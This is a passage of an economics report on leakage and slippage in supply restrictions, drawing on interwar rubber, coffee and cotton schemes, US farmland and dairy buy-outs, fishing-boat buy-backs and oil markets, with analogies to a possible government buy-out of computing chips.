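Trade records have broader coverage, but they don't establish cause. The Oxford Martin School's *Beef and dairy drive 41% of biodiversity damage linked to global farmland* links about 18% of farmland's carbon and biodiversity losses to internationally traded food. This shows where the damage from trade occurs, but not how much of it any conservation scheme caused.

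*It's time to fix the biodiversity leak*, by Balmford, Ball and colleagues, describes the same gap in nature conservation. When a new reserve pushes loggers or farmers into the next valley, satellites can at least show the clearing. In the buffer zones of 423 protected areas in East Africa, forest loss often exceeded the regional average, particularly around national parks that had slowed clearing inside their boundaries. Even when the clearing is visible, it is difficult to prove that a reserve caused it. When a reserve instead raises the price of a crop, the farmer who responds may live in another country, act years later and never have heard of the reserve. Conservation targets also usually stop at a border, so few people look for leakage beyond it. In a survey of 100 managers of tropical conservation projects, 37% didn't know the concept of leakage.

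Balmford and colleagues compare two hypothetical projects that each return 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature. The first takes soy fields in Brazil out of production, and the lost soy is replaced mainly by Argentina, the United States, Paraguay, Uruguay and China, most of which have less biodiversity to lose. According to the University of Cambridge, the local gains from this project could be about five times the harm elsewhere. The second project takes over British land that grows wheat, barley and oilseed rape. Imports replace those crops, with 40% of the damage abroad falling on Australia, and the total harm abroad could be five times the gains in Britain.

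Both calculations assume that other countries replace all of the lost output, in proportion to their current share of trade. Output leakage is therefore 100% in each case, but leakage measured in harm to biodiversity is about 20% for Brazil and 500% for Britain. That harm shrinks in proportion if less output moves, so the British project would break even at 20% displacement and do net damage above that. The Brazilian project has a net benefit at any displacement rate up to 100%. The assumption that current trade shares predict which countries expand is probably the weaker one, because a country that exports a lot today may have little spare land.

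### What to record before a scheme starts

The baseline should be fixed first, along with the data and method behind it. West (2025) explains that a forest carbon project can generally claim more credits the worse the deforestation it says it prevented. Choosing the baseline late leaves room to exaggerate this. A poor baseline can also make leakage look low if it includes output that was about to disappear anyway, since nobody needs to replace that output. Filewod and McCarney suspect this of some farmland schemes, including the one behind a disputed 20% estimate for the United States, because farmers tend to enrol poor land that they might have stopped farming anyway.

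The record should also name the market, including every country whose producers could respond, and the unit of measurement, such as chips or operations per second. One forest project that Filewod and McCarney examined began its leakage calculation by excluding expected exports, which made up 87% of the lost output. For a compute reduction, a calculation that stopped at the national border would miss most of the relevant response from producers.

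A leakage estimate also needs to state the period it covers, because leakage can rise or fall over time. Daigneault notes that forest leakage rates often decline when researchers measure over a longer period, but in the previous section's factory example, leakage rose from 7% to 62% once new plants opened. Evaluators who commit in advance to reporting estimates at, say, one, five and ten years can't later pick the most flattering one.

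Finally, the evaluator should give a range. Carbon-credit rules often let developers choose a deduction from a permitted range, and in the projects that Filewod and McCarney sampled, developers usually chose one near the bottom. Filewod and McCarney recommend using the upper end wherever a scheme affects a market, which makes sense for credits that allow someone else to pollute. A government deciding whether to pay for a cut needs both ends of the range. With leakage of 58% to 78%, as in British Columbia, a scheme that retires 100 units at 1 million each reduces supply by a net 22 to 42 units, and each unit of net reduction costs 2.4 million to 4.5 million.

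## What happened when one country restricted a crop sold worldwide?

Between the world wars, Britain restricted rubber from two of its colonies, Brazil destroyed coffee and the United States paid farmers to grow less cotton. Each country began with about half or more of the world's supply of its crop, and in each case growers elsewhere expanded production. It is harder to say how much of that expansion the restrictions caused, because new kinds of tyre, new railways and the Depression also changed these markets.

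### Rubber, 1922 to 1928

Planters expected a boom around 1920, but improvements in tyre manufacture helped cause a slump instead, according to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*. Britain responded in 1922 with the Stevenson scheme, which limited exports from Malaya and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka). In 1919, Malaya had exported more rubber than the rest of the world combined. Committees assessed each estate's productive capacity, known as its standard production. The Hokitika Guardian (1922), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that exports would at first be limited to 60% of this figure, and that the limit would then change quarterly with the price. Exports above the limit faced a prohibitive duty. The government did not buy rubber or compensate planters, so planters bore the cost of lost sales and rubber buyers paid a higher price.

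The scheme aimed at a London rubber price of 15 pence a pound. Hansard (1926), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives production costs of about 10 pence. The Dutch refused to join. British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) agreed to limit their exports voluntarily if the scheme was compulsory in Malaya and Ceylon, but they grew only 25% to 30% of the Dutch colony's rubber.

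In 1925 the price of rubber rose from 18 pence in January to 56 pence in June, nearly four times the target. It dipped to about 42 pence and was back at 56 by December. Restriction was only part of the reason. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* explains that manufacturers had just introduced low-pressure tyres, which needed about two pounds more rubber each. Britain let producers export their full standard production for most of 1926, but announced that it would restrict exports again if the price averaged less than 21 pence. It ended the scheme in November 1928.

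Growers planted almost no rubber from 1920 to 1922, and little more until prices rose in late 1924. Smallholders in the Dutch East Indies then planted heavily from 1925 to 1927, partly to replace trees they had exhausted by tapping too hard. A rubber tree takes roughly six years to become productive, so most of the new trees couldn't add to supply until the early 1930s, after the scheme had ended and the Depression had cut demand.

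But Dutch output rose well before then. In July 1925 the colonial secretary, Leo Amery, told Parliament that both the producing area and the output had increased, especially among smallholders (Hansard 1925). The extra rubber must have come mostly from trees planted by 1920, which were reaching maturity or yielding more because their owners tapped them harder. Only harder tapping in response to the price was leakage, and Amery had no accurate statistics for the Dutch colony that would separate it from the rest of the increase.

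Amery conceded in Hansard's *Rubber Output Restriction* that the scheme benefited producers it did not restrict, but he saw no reason to expect long-run harm to British interests. That forecast was risky because of the trees planted from 1925 to 1927. High prices also gave manufacturers a reason to use reclaimed rubber from old tyres. This substitute was a second loss for planters, who wanted a better price, though a government that wants less of a good produced would welcome one.

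### Brazilian coffee

According to Topik's *Cornering the Market*, Brazil grew 80% of the world's coffee in 1906. It mostly supported the price by buying coffee instead of limiting exports. In 1906, the state of São Paulo, backed by foreign lenders and exporters, began buying half of Brazil's crop and storing it in Europe and the United States. The federal government paid for another round of purchases during the First World War by issuing currency, and for a third in 1921 with European loans. São Paulo made the programme permanent in 1924.

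Officials had considered the risk that rivals would expand. They toured other coffee-growing countries and concluded that none had as much cheap, fertile, accessible land as their own, or enough workers. New trees took five or six years to bear, and drinkers bought nearly as much coffee when the price rose. A serious challenge therefore seemed decades away.

The first problem came from Brazil's own growers. High prices and guaranteed purchases encouraged them to produce more, and São Paulo borrowed abroad to store the growing surplus (Robles-Baez, Medina and Bucheli, 2025, *The Political Economy of Commodity Cartel Formation*). These were open-market purchases of the kind discussed earlier, so every producer was free to respond. When the crash of 1929 ended the foreign loans, the price collapsed.

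The federal government then taxed coffee and used the money to buy and destroy it. By 1944 it had destroyed about 78 million bags, equal to three years of world exports, or roughly a fifth of each year's exports over 14 years. In 1932 Time magazine reported that the price of Brazilian coffee in New York had risen by about 40% since the burning began, while other commodity prices stayed low. Because the Depression was holding down demand, this is fairly good evidence that less coffee was reaching buyers and that rival producers had not yet replaced the lost supply.

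Colombia gained the most, with exports growing from about 500,000 bags in 1903 to 3 million in 1929. Rocha García (2021), in *Un bicentenario del café en Colombia*, concludes that Brazil's policy of withholding coffee helped Colombia grow from a minor exporter into a rival with power over the price. But he also describes new railways and steamships, and a 1907 American rule requiring importers to report the port of origin, which helped Colombian growers earn a premium for quality. Some of Colombia's growth would have happened without Brazil's policy.

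People at the time disagreed about how closely Colombian and Brazilian coffee competed. Mariano Ospina, who led Colombia's coffee growers' federation, argued that his country sold a different product. Its mild coffee earned about 20% more than Brazil's, and most of Brazil's surplus was of low quality. If he was right, destroying that surplus did little for Colombian sales. But when the two countries negotiated minimum prices in 1936, they haggled over a cent a pound because both expected buyers to switch if the price gap changed. The two coffees were probably close enough substitutes for a large Brazilian cut to help Colombia, though less than if they had been identical.

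Historians also disagree about why Colombia did not cooperate sooner. The political scientist Robert Bates portrayed the federation as united against a deal with Brazil, but Robles-Baez and colleagues found evidence in its archives that it was split. Large estates, which depended on hired labour and couldn't easily change crops, favoured limits on output. Family farms mostly opposed them because they could turn to food crops when coffee was cheap. These farms dominated the fastest-growing coffee region, so the producers best placed to replace the coffee Brazil held back had the least reason to join a deal.

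The 1936 agreement soon failed, partly because Colombia couldn't finance its side. The growers' federation first asked for a loan of 500,000 pesos and within months estimated that it needed 6 million. Brazil gave up in November 1937 and let its coffee onto the market. In 1938 the price fell by about 25% and Brazil's exports rose by about 40%, which implies that its earnings rose by about 5%. The gain may have been temporary, because foreign merchants were rebuilding their stocks, but it was no longer clear that restraint earned Brazil more money. A lasting agreement came only in 1940, after the war had closed European markets. The United States, by then almost the only large buyer left, enforced import quotas.

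### American cotton from 1933

The price of cotton fell from 18 cents a pound in April 1929 to 5.1 cents in 1932, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 let the government pay farmers who agreed to reduce their acreage or output. This was the first time the federal government paid farmers to restrict production, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933*. A tax on processors, such as cotton mills, funded the payments until the Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1936. From 1938, general tax revenue paid for the subsidies, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Agricultural Adjustment Act*.

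The 1933 crop was already in the ground, so the government paid farmers to plough some of it up. In Arkansas alone it wanted to remove about a million acres. Overall, farmers reduced acreage by 25%, yet they produced more in 1933 than in 1932. Good growing conditions may explain part of this, and farmers who choose which rows to destroy also tend to choose the worst. Output fell sharply in 1934, when the government changed the programme and a severe drought struck, so the programme was not responsible for the whole fall.

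By late 1934 critics were warning that the South was losing its foreign customers for good. Time reported that the region's share of the world's cotton supply had fallen from 60% to about 50%, and that exports in the first nine months of the year were 1.4 million bales below those of 1933. The agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, rejected this view and announced more restriction for 1935.

The fall in market share could not settle the argument. Suppose that the United States starts with 60 of every 100 bales. Three quite different histories would leave it with half the market:

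| | US output | Foreign output | World output | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| US cuts by a third, nobody responds | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| US cuts by a sixth, foreign growers replace it all | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| US cuts nothing, foreign growers expand anyway | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |

Leakage is zero in the second row and 100% in the third, and the last row has no cut for other countries to replace. A country's loss of share is evidence of leakage only alongside figures for world output and an estimate of how much foreign output would have grown anyway.

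Foreign cotton production had started growing before the restriction. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* dates a substantial increase to the decade after the First World War, when American output was roughly flat. In *Agricultural Marketing Revolving Fund*, a congressional hearing that seems to predate the 1933 Act, a congressman observed that foreign production was rising while America's fell. Brazil's coffee crisis added to the growth, since planters in São Paulo turned some of their land over to cotton, as Topik mentions. The crisis gave them a reason to switch even without American restriction, although a higher cotton price made switching more attractive.

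Cotton grows from seed to harvest within a year, so foreign farmers with suitable land could respond to the 1933 programme by the next season. American farmers could return to cotton just as quickly, and after the Supreme Court's decision they harvested a record crop in 1937. Myrdal suggests in *An American Dilemma* that many planters may never have believed the reduction was permanent. By 1938 the price had fallen back to 8.2 cents, and *Time* saw little prospect of reducing the huge unsold stock.

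Later research has not settled how large the leakage was. In a dissertation on American cotton exports, Hervey found that the US share of the world market fell steadily over 40 years while Brazil, Mexico and Sudan gained. However, the measures of American export policy in his model were so closely correlated that he had trouble separating their effects. In *The Fibers of American Order*, Ferguson argues that by the end of the Second World War cotton interests were using American trade policy to create and dominate world markets. That is hard to reconcile with the critics' 1934 warning that the markets were permanently lost.

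### How long a large share protected the restricting country

Assuming a demand elasticity of 0.2 and a foreign supply elasticity of 0.05 until new trees bear and 1 afterwards, Brazil's 80% share in 1906 implies leakage of about 5% at first and 50% in the long run. Gerona puts Brazil's share of world coffee exports at almost 57% in 1929–1933, which would raise long-run leakage to 68%. Restriction therefore becomes less effective as rivals grow. But Brazil didn't cap its own growers, so growers in Brazil and abroad would together have replaced about 83% of the cut in the long run at either share.

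Brazil's advantage lasted about twenty years. *Coffee, Valorization of (Brazil)* concludes that control worked while the country grew most of the world's coffee, and that its share declined after the late 1920s. Britain's rubber colonies had much less time. Output not covered by the restrictions rose within three years, and heavy planting began soon after. Rubber and coffee trees take about equally long to mature, so the difference probably came from price. Brazil sold the coffee from its early purchases within a few years, whereas rubber reached nearly four times its target price, which gave smallholders a reason to plant.

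By 1992 Brazil had 27% of the coffee market, and the United States grew only about 20% of the world's cotton in 1986–88, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. These figures don't isolate the long-run effect of restriction, because half a century of wars, frosts, new technology and other farm policies intervened.

A near-monopoly may not be enough to raise the price. Around 1900 the Mexican state of Yucatán grew all the world's sisal, a fibre used to bind wheat, but manila fibre from the Philippines competed with it. By 1910 International Harvester, an American machinery maker, was buying over 90% of Yucatán's crop. Growers repeatedly tried to withhold sisal from the market and failed, mostly because they lacked money and unity. Similarly, a government that dominates one type of chip could have little power over computing if buyers can use another type.

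The restrictions on rubber, coffee and cotton left the trees and fields in place, so when controls lapsed, the restricted output could return on top of what rivals had added in the meantime. A coffee tree bears for 25 to 35 years, so planting in response to a brief price rise can depress the market for a generation. Chips become outdated much sooner, so extra foreign chips would matter for less time, although the factories built to make them could go on to produce newer ones. Storage would also be less useful for chips, which would lose value each year, than it was for coffee, which Brazil could keep for several years with little loss of quality.

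## What happened when governments paid to retire farmland, herds and fishing boats?

The rubber, coffee and cotton schemes mostly left the trees and fields ready for use. Since then, governments have also paid owners to retire land, animals or boats. Much of the replacement measured in these later schemes came from nearby, such as pasture on the same farm or boats in the same harbour, so it counts as slippage, not leakage.

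### Farmland

The US Conservation Reserve Program began in 1986, originally to reduce soil erosion. It pays farmers rent to keep cropland out of production for 10 to 15 years. Farmers offer particular fields and name a price, and the government chooses among the bids. Under the early rules, a field qualified only if a farmer had cropped it in two of the previous five years, and enrolment could not normally exceed 25% of a county's cropland (Uchida 2014, *Indirect Land Use Effects of Conservation*). The programme costs about $2 billion a year. Hellerstein, in *USDA Land Retirement Programs*, reports that it retired more than 34 million acres, and cites an estimate that about 8% of enrolled land would have left production anyway.

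Retiring one field can bring another into crops in several ways, and Uchida tests one that occurs within a single farm. A farmer divides land of middling quality between crops and pasture so that the last acre of each earns the same. After retiring some cropland, the farmer has more labour and machinery for each remaining acre, so an extra acre of crops earns more than an extra acre of pasture. The farmer then ploughs up pasture until the two returns are equal again.

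Retiring farmland can cause slippage by raising crop prices. Fleming (2010), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, adds two ways it can happen through neighbours. A farmer whose tractor sits idle after retiring land can rent it out cheaply, which makes it worthwhile for someone nearby to plough more. Neighbours may also start cropping grassland because they hope to enrol it later.

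A data-centre company could behave like the farmer with spare pasture. If retiring old chips frees up power, cooling and engineers, it becomes cheaper to install new ones.

The best-known estimate, published by the agricultural economist JunJie Wu in 2000, is that farmers brought about 20 acres of other land into crops for every 100 acres retired in the central United States. The new cropland offset 9% of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion. Both figures are below 20%, presumably because the new fields eroded less easily than the retired ones.

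Wu compared farming districts with high and low enrolment. Bucholtz and Roberts (2002), in *Slippage or Spurious Correlation*, argued that such a comparison could find slippage where there was none. Most of the retired land was poorer than average, and farmers tend to move poor land in and out of crops as conditions change. Suppose one district is hilly and another flat. The hilly district will enrol more land, because its owners give up little by retiring it. It will probably also have more newly ploughed land in any decade, with or without the programme. The comparison would wrongly attribute the extra ploughing to the programme.

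Roberts and Bucholtz (2005) reproduced Wu's result in a published comment, *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, and then tried to correct for this problem. After the corrections, they found no convincing evidence of slippage. They also pointed out, as Wu had, that his data couldn't reveal slippage through prices, because a higher crop price affects every district at once and so distorts the comparison between them. His 20% therefore covers only local effects.

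Wu (2005), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, replied that the programme's rules and enrolment data didn't fit the claim that farmers' own land-use choices drove the differences between regions. He also cited a Hausman test, which compared an ordinary estimate with one that used only the differences in enrolment explained by how easily the soil erodes. If the two estimates agree, the ordinary one is probably sound. Roberts and Bucholtz (2006) answered in a rejoinder that erodibility was probably correlated with other influences on land use that the model left out. Both estimates could then be biased in the same way, and their agreement would show little. This objection is hard to dismiss, because erodible land is often poor land that farmers plough and abandon anyway.

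Fleming's study was one of two later ones that used better data. He took satellite images of 1,053 counties and measured how much forest, grassland and wetland became farmland between 1992 and 2001. He used enrolment from two years before the period began, to reduce the risk that farmers were making enrolment and ploughing decisions together. He estimated slippage at about 4%, or 3% after allowing for neighbouring counties' influence on each other. Most of it came from grassland, which is the cheapest to convert. Using earlier enrolment doesn't fully answer the original criticism, because lasting features of a county, such as hilly land, could affect both earlier enrolment and later ploughing.

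Uchida followed individual grain farms through the agricultural censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992, so fixed differences between farms don't affect his estimates. He limited the sample to farms whose total size hadn't changed. Participants cropped about 14 additional acres of their own land for every 100 they enrolled. Regional estimates of this slippage ranged from about 10% in the Corn Belt to 35% in the Southern Plains. Slippage was larger on farms with plenty of uncropped land, as the theory predicts, and about 10 percentage points higher among farmers who also received crop price support. In an earlier version, Uchida (2011), in *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program*, had put the main figure at 25%.

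None of these estimates includes the effect of higher prices. Carey estimated that effect for wheat in *The Relevance of Offsetting Policy Effects* by modelling how retirement changed the price and then how the price changed plantings. The result was between 8% and 23%.

| Study | Evidence | Slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's original paper | Comparison of farming districts | 20% |
| Roberts and Bucholtz | The same data, with corrections | No convincing evidence |
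| Fleming | Satellite images of counties | 3–4% |
| Uchida | The same grain farms over ten years | 14%, on participants' own land |
| Carey | Wheat prices and plantings | 8–23%, through the price of wheat |

Fleming's county figure is lower than Uchida's, although it should be higher because it includes ploughing by neighbours as well as by participants. This suggests that differences in samples and methods affect the estimates as much as the programme does. Local slippage is probably between zero and 20%, though the evidence for the top of that range is weak. If price effects for other crops were similar to those for wheat and could be added to the local effects, total slippage would be roughly 8% to 43%, excluding any response by farmers abroad.

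The programme also reduced harvests by less than one would expect from its acreage, because much of the land was poor and some was already fallow or in hay. Similarly, if a government paid a flat rate per chip, owners would mostly offer slow ones.

Because the government rents the land, the cut can also reverse when contracts end. Fleming cites figures showing that about 10.5% of the land enrolled in 1992 had left the programme by 1997, and that farmers returned about 62% of the land that left to crops. Later turnover was higher. FERN, an American news organisation that covers food and farming, cites a government analysis in which owners did not re-enrol 64% of the land in contracts that expired between 2013 and 2016. By the 2019 fiscal year the programme held 22 million acres. Some of the land that left stayed in grass or trees, so the decline in enrolment overstates the return to farming.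 But Jacobson (2013) found that some land was more likely to be farmed after leaving the programme than if it had never enrolled.

### Herds

In the mid-1980s American dairy farmers produced more milk than they could sell at the government's support price, and the government bought the surplus. Under the Dairy Termination Program of 1986 and 1987, farmers named the payment they would accept for giving up dairying. The Department of Agriculture accepted about 14,000 bids. These farmers sent around 1.5 million cattle for slaughter or export, nearly a million of them milk cows. They agreed to stay out of dairying for five years and to keep their barns and milking equipment out of dairy use for the same period, so a farmer couldn't sell the cows and lease the parlour to a neighbour.

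The retired herds had produced about 12 billion pounds of milk a year, more than 8% of the national total. Yet national output was about 143 billion pounds both in 1985, before the programme, and in 1987, and it rose to about 145 billion in 1988. The national herd shrank, but the remaining cows gave more milk.

The estimate of slippage depends on what total output would have been without the programme. If output would have stayed at its 1985 level, other farmers replaced nearly all of the retired milk. But milk per cow had been rising for decades. If output would have grown by 2% a year, it would have reached about 149 billion pounds in 1987, which makes the net reduction about 6 billion pounds and slippage about 50%. Growth may also have been slower than usual because the government was cutting its support price at the same time.

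Chip performance improves much faster than milk yield per cow, so national computing power could easily be higher two years after a large buy-out than before it, even if the buy-out had worked as intended.

The Netherlands has more recently paid livestock farmers to close, mainly to reduce nitrogen pollution in nature reserves. In May 2023 the European Commission approved two Dutch schemes worth about €1.47 billion in total. The Commission required farmers to guarantee that the closure was permanent and that they would not start the same breeding activity elsewhere in the Netherlands or the EU. As worded, the condition would not stop a farmer from starting again outside the EU, for example in Britain or Ukraine.

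A restart ban stops a paid owner from using the money to build the same farm across the border. The authorities can enforce it because they know who signed, but it does not cover Danish or Spanish competitors. If Dutch closures raise the European price of pork, those competitors earn more per pig and may build more barns. The ban therefore prevents displacement by participants but not leakage through the market. It may even let competitors expand more, since they do not have to compete with the Dutch farmers who would have moved.

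The Dutch schemes also limit competitors inside the Netherlands. Farmers there need production rights to keep pigs, poultry or dairy cattle, and the schemes cancel rights that belonged to participants. A neighbour who wants more animals has to buy rights from another farmer, so the total can't simply return to its old level. Farmers elsewhere in Europe don't need Dutch rights, so this limit doesn't apply to them. In a chip buy-out, a promise not to rebuild abroad would restrain the companies that took the money, but a rival could still order more chips.

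### Fishing boats

Governments in OECD countries spent about $430 million on retiring fishing capacity in 2005. The OECD's *Reducing Fishing Capacity* (2009) concluded that buy-backs can be useful in certain circumstances, but their effects don't last on their own. Unless managers also control the fishery, the remaining boats fish harder, owners bring unused licences back into use, or newcomers enter.

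Unused, or latent, licences can undermine a fishing buy-back because a successful one makes them valuable. Suppose a fishery has 100 licences, of which owners use 60. If the government buys 20 of the unused licences, the catch stays the same. If it buys 20 working boats with their licences, fishing becomes more profitable for the remaining boats, and some owners of the 40 unused licences start fishing. The OECD therefore advises governments to target both used and unused licences. Unused building permits and power contracts could undermine a data-centre buy-out in the same way.

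Australia's south-east trawl fishery had a quota system, but a 1998 buy-back there still missed its target for reducing fishing effort. It retired mostly unused capacity, and according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, owners apparently used the money from their idle licences to improve the boats they were already fishing with. Profits rose for the boats that remained, but the government ran another buy-back in 2005.

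Owners who are paid to retire a boat can also buy another and keep fishing. New England required owners to scrap or sink their boats or commit them to some other use, and to surrender their federal fishing permits. Several sellers nonetheless bought new boats with the proceeds and returned to the fishery. The first two rounds of the European Union's fleet-reduction programmes had no controls to stop owners from replacing a retired boat with a new one of the same capacity. Italy later allowed owners to build a new trawler only if they scrapped one at least 20% larger.

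Such a rule limits size but not necessarily catching power, because a boat of the same length can carry a stronger engine, better nets and better electronics. If a government retires 30 of 100 identical boats and the other 70 become 3% more powerful each year, the fleet regains its original catching power in about 12 years. Similarly, if owners raised the average power of their remaining chips by 30% a year, they would offset a 30% cut in chips in about 16 months. However, such improvements count as slippage only if the buy-back itself encourages them.

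British Columbia's salmon fishery had five buy-backs between 1970 and 2000. In the late 1990s, after the first four, catching the salmon still cost more than the fish were worth, partly because the earlier reductions had worn off and partly because farmed salmon and poor runs had cut earnings. Norway had more lasting success with its purse seiners, which catch shoaling fish in large encircling nets. Owners gave up their fishing concessions along with their boats, and their quotas passed to the remaining boats. After the industry took over the financing in 1996, the number of these vessels fell from 111 to 94. Because the quotas were transferred, the scheme lowered the cost of catching the fish but not the permitted catch.

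### The Pacific trawl buy-back

The most detailed evidence comes from the groundfish fishery off California, Oregon and Washington, where trawlers catch bottom-dwelling species such as rockfish and sole. The US government declared the fishery a disaster in 2000, and in 2003 it invited owners to name a price for giving up their boats and permits. It ranked the bids by each boat's past revenue per dollar requested and paid $46 million for 91 of the 108 boats offered. Those 91 boats made up over a third of the trawl fleet and had earned about 40% of its revenue in 2002. Owners could never use them for commercial fishing again. Public funds covered $10 million, and the owners of the remaining boats had to repay the rest through a fee on their catch.

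*Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026) followed 70 trawlers that stayed after the buy-back and fished every year from 1994 to 2010. It compared how their revenue changed in ports that had lost many boats and in ports that had lost few. The retired boats had earned 61% of groundfish revenue in Eureka and 15% in San Francisco.

For each percentage point of local capacity that the buy-back removed, a remaining trawler's annual revenue rose by about 1.4%. At the average reduction of 27.7%, that is a gain of 47%. Groundfish landings per trawler more than doubled at that reduction. The boats made no more trips but caught more on each one, including more of the cheaper species. Over seven years the 70 boats gained about $24 million after fees and running costs, or $4.66 for every dollar of fees they paid. The ratio falls to about 1.5 if they are charged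 the full annual cost of repaying the loan.

Boats in the ports with the largest reductions gained almost $600,000 each over the seven years, while boats in ports with hardly any reduction lost about $10,000 each because their owners still paid the fee. When Strabo and colleagues included trawlers that fished only in some years, they found no clear effect on revenue.

The study's own tests showed that revenues before 2003 had been falling faster in the ports that later lost the most boats, which weakens the comparison with other ports. Strabo and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low, because the decline would have continued without the buy-back. That is plausible, but revenues in those ports might instead have recovered.

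These results are good for the fishing industry but less encouraging for anyone who wants to cut output. A port that lost 28% of its catching power, and whose remaining boats more than doubled their landings, could end up landing more fish than before. Strabo and colleagues cite earlier research by Watson and Johnson, who found that landings rose in the ports most affected by the buy-back. The total catch did not necessarily rise. The new study compares ports with each other and filters out changes that affected the whole fishery, such as limits on the catch per trip. Those limits, rather than the number of boats, may well have determined how much fish was landed.

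Some of the capacity also moved elsewhere. Residents of Astoria and Newport, two Oregon fishing towns, reported that sellers had spent their payments on other boats, unused permits and crab pots.

The remaining chip owners could still gain from higher computing prices and would have more reason to run their machines at full capacity, even though chips don't draw on a common stock as fishing boats do.

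### Buying out owners who saw it coming

In 2005 the fisheries economists Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila argued that owners who expect a buy-back build too many boats. Suppose a new boat costs $1 million and would earn $900,000 over its life, with all amounts in today's money, so nobody builds it. Now suppose investors expect the government to buy the boat in ten years for $400,000, when its remaining earnings would be worth only $200,000. The sale raises the boat's value by $200,000 to $1.1 million, so building it becomes profitable.

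In this example, investors break even if they think a buy-out has a 50% chance of happening, and build boats if they think it more likely. The government later pays to remove boats that were built only because investors expected a buy-out. Those boats fish until they are removed, so the programme may increase the catch over the whole period.

The same expectation can keep existing boats in business, because an owner who would have left this year may wait for an offer. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* cites anecdotal evidence that Norwegian boat owners had a preliminary plan to finance a buy-back themselves but shelved it when they learned that public money was available. American farmers who plough grassland in the hope of enrolling it later respond to a similar incentive.

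The usual reply is that the government should make a single, final offer. If owners believe no other offer will follow, a boat built afterwards is worth only what it can earn from fishing. With repeated rounds, each purchase also makes the remaining licences more valuable, so owners hold out for a better price. A single offer avoids this. The OECD warns that continuous funding raises the price of boats and licences, and so the cost of the next buy-back.

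But with a single offer, the government has to guess the right price at the first attempt, and in Taiwan the early offers may have been too low to attract enough sellers. In British Columbia, people involved in the 1998–2000 buy-back believed that repeated bidding had retired many more large salmon boats, and at lower cost, than a single round could have. These rounds belonged to one programme, so a government could hold several rounds within a few months and still rule out another programme. Convincing owners that there won't be another is harder, and few people in British Columbia could have believed such a promise by the time of the fifth buy-back.

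The Pacific trawl programme relied less on promises. It judged each boat by its revenue from 1998 to 2001, so an owner who heard about the auction in 2003 couldn't improve a bid by fishing more or buying a bigger engine. The government also announced that it would later divide the catch into individual quotas based on fishing records up to 2003, so extra fishing after that date would not earn a larger quota.

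Strabo and colleagues credit these cut-off dates with preventing a new round of investment, since the gains from the buy-back lasted until the quota system began in 2011. Their evidence is consistent with that explanation, but they had no similar fishery without a cut-off date for comparison. A cut-off can also come too late. Clark and colleagues found that owners who foresee a quota system may overinvest before it arrives. The same could happen with chips if a government debated a buy-out for two years and then paid for every chip installed by the day the law passed.

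### Fleets that cross borders

The governments running these programmes all had some power over the boats that stayed, because those boats fished under their jurisdiction. When several countries fish the same stock, one country's buy-back leaves more fish for foreign boats to catch and gives them room to sell in the home market, which domestic boats used to supply.

*Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* gives two examples. Italy paid to retire boats that caught swordfish in the Mediterranean with drift nets, and other countries expanded their own swordfish fleets. Japan and Taiwan retired some of the large vessels that catch tuna on long lines in the Pacific, through an industry body, the Organization for the Promotion of Responsible Tuna Fisheries. Countries outside the arrangement added longliners, especially boats under 24 metres, and this offset some of the gains.

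The retired boats themselves can also go on fishing under another flag. Norway let owners in its buy-back sell their vessels abroad, and early European schemes accepted transfer outside EU waters as an alternative to scrapping. Requiring owners to scrap their boats prevents these transfers, but it doesn't stop a foreign owner from building a new boat.

The chapter concludes that buy-backs by one country are likely to fail in shared fisheries unless the countries with most of the fishing capacity take part and can keep newcomers out. It doesn't give a leakage rate for either case, or estimate how much the foreign fleets would have grown without the buy-backs. Its evidence shows that foreign fleets can undermine a national buy-back, but not that they always cancel it.

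Leakage may also be stronger in a shared fishery than in the market for chips. Retiring a boat leaves more fish in the water, which lowers foreign boats' costs even if the price of fish doesn't change. When a country retires a chip, foreign producers gain mainly through higher prices, unless the chip goes abroad or its retirement frees factory capacity for their orders.

The tuna case also suggests that countries that restrict supply might have some influence over those that don't if they buy much of the product. Japan buys most of the high-grade tuna that people eat raw, and a longliner that couldn't sell there would struggle to make a profit. A country with that much buying power could put pressure on fleets that ignored the agreement by refusing their catches. Italy's buy-back gave it no comparable influence over the foreign boats that expanded.

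## How much of a cut in oil or coal is made up elsewhere?

Other producers probably replace a little over half of the oil that a scheme retires, according to models of the world market. The market for coal power is more regional. When a German plant closes, plants in neighbouring countries make up much of the lost electricity, and European rules on emission permits can undo part of the remaining cut in emissions.

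### Replacement through the oil price

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen if someone bought a profitable oil field and closed it. It uses the simplest leakage formula, e / (e + d), in which every remaining producer can respond. Its leakage rate therefore includes slippage in the country where the field is closed.

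Prest and colleagues took the elasticities from published research and looked for long-run estimates, since a retired field would have produced for years. Many studies measure how drivers respond to the price of petrol, not how buyers respond to the price of crude oil. Crude makes up only about half of the pump price, so they halved those estimates. They also dropped three demand estimates as implausibly large or small. The remaining 21 demand estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.53 and averaged 0.33. Nine supply estimates ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and averaged 0.42.

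The average supply and demand estimates together give leakage of 56%, and 10,000 random pairings of the individual estimates give an average of 57%. Pairing the least responsive supply with the most responsive demand gives 32%, and the opposite pairing gives 82%. The supply estimates are weaker evidence than the demand estimates. There are only nine, some come from simulation models, and at least three come from studies that the economist Stephen Brown wrote or co-wrote, so they are not fully independent.

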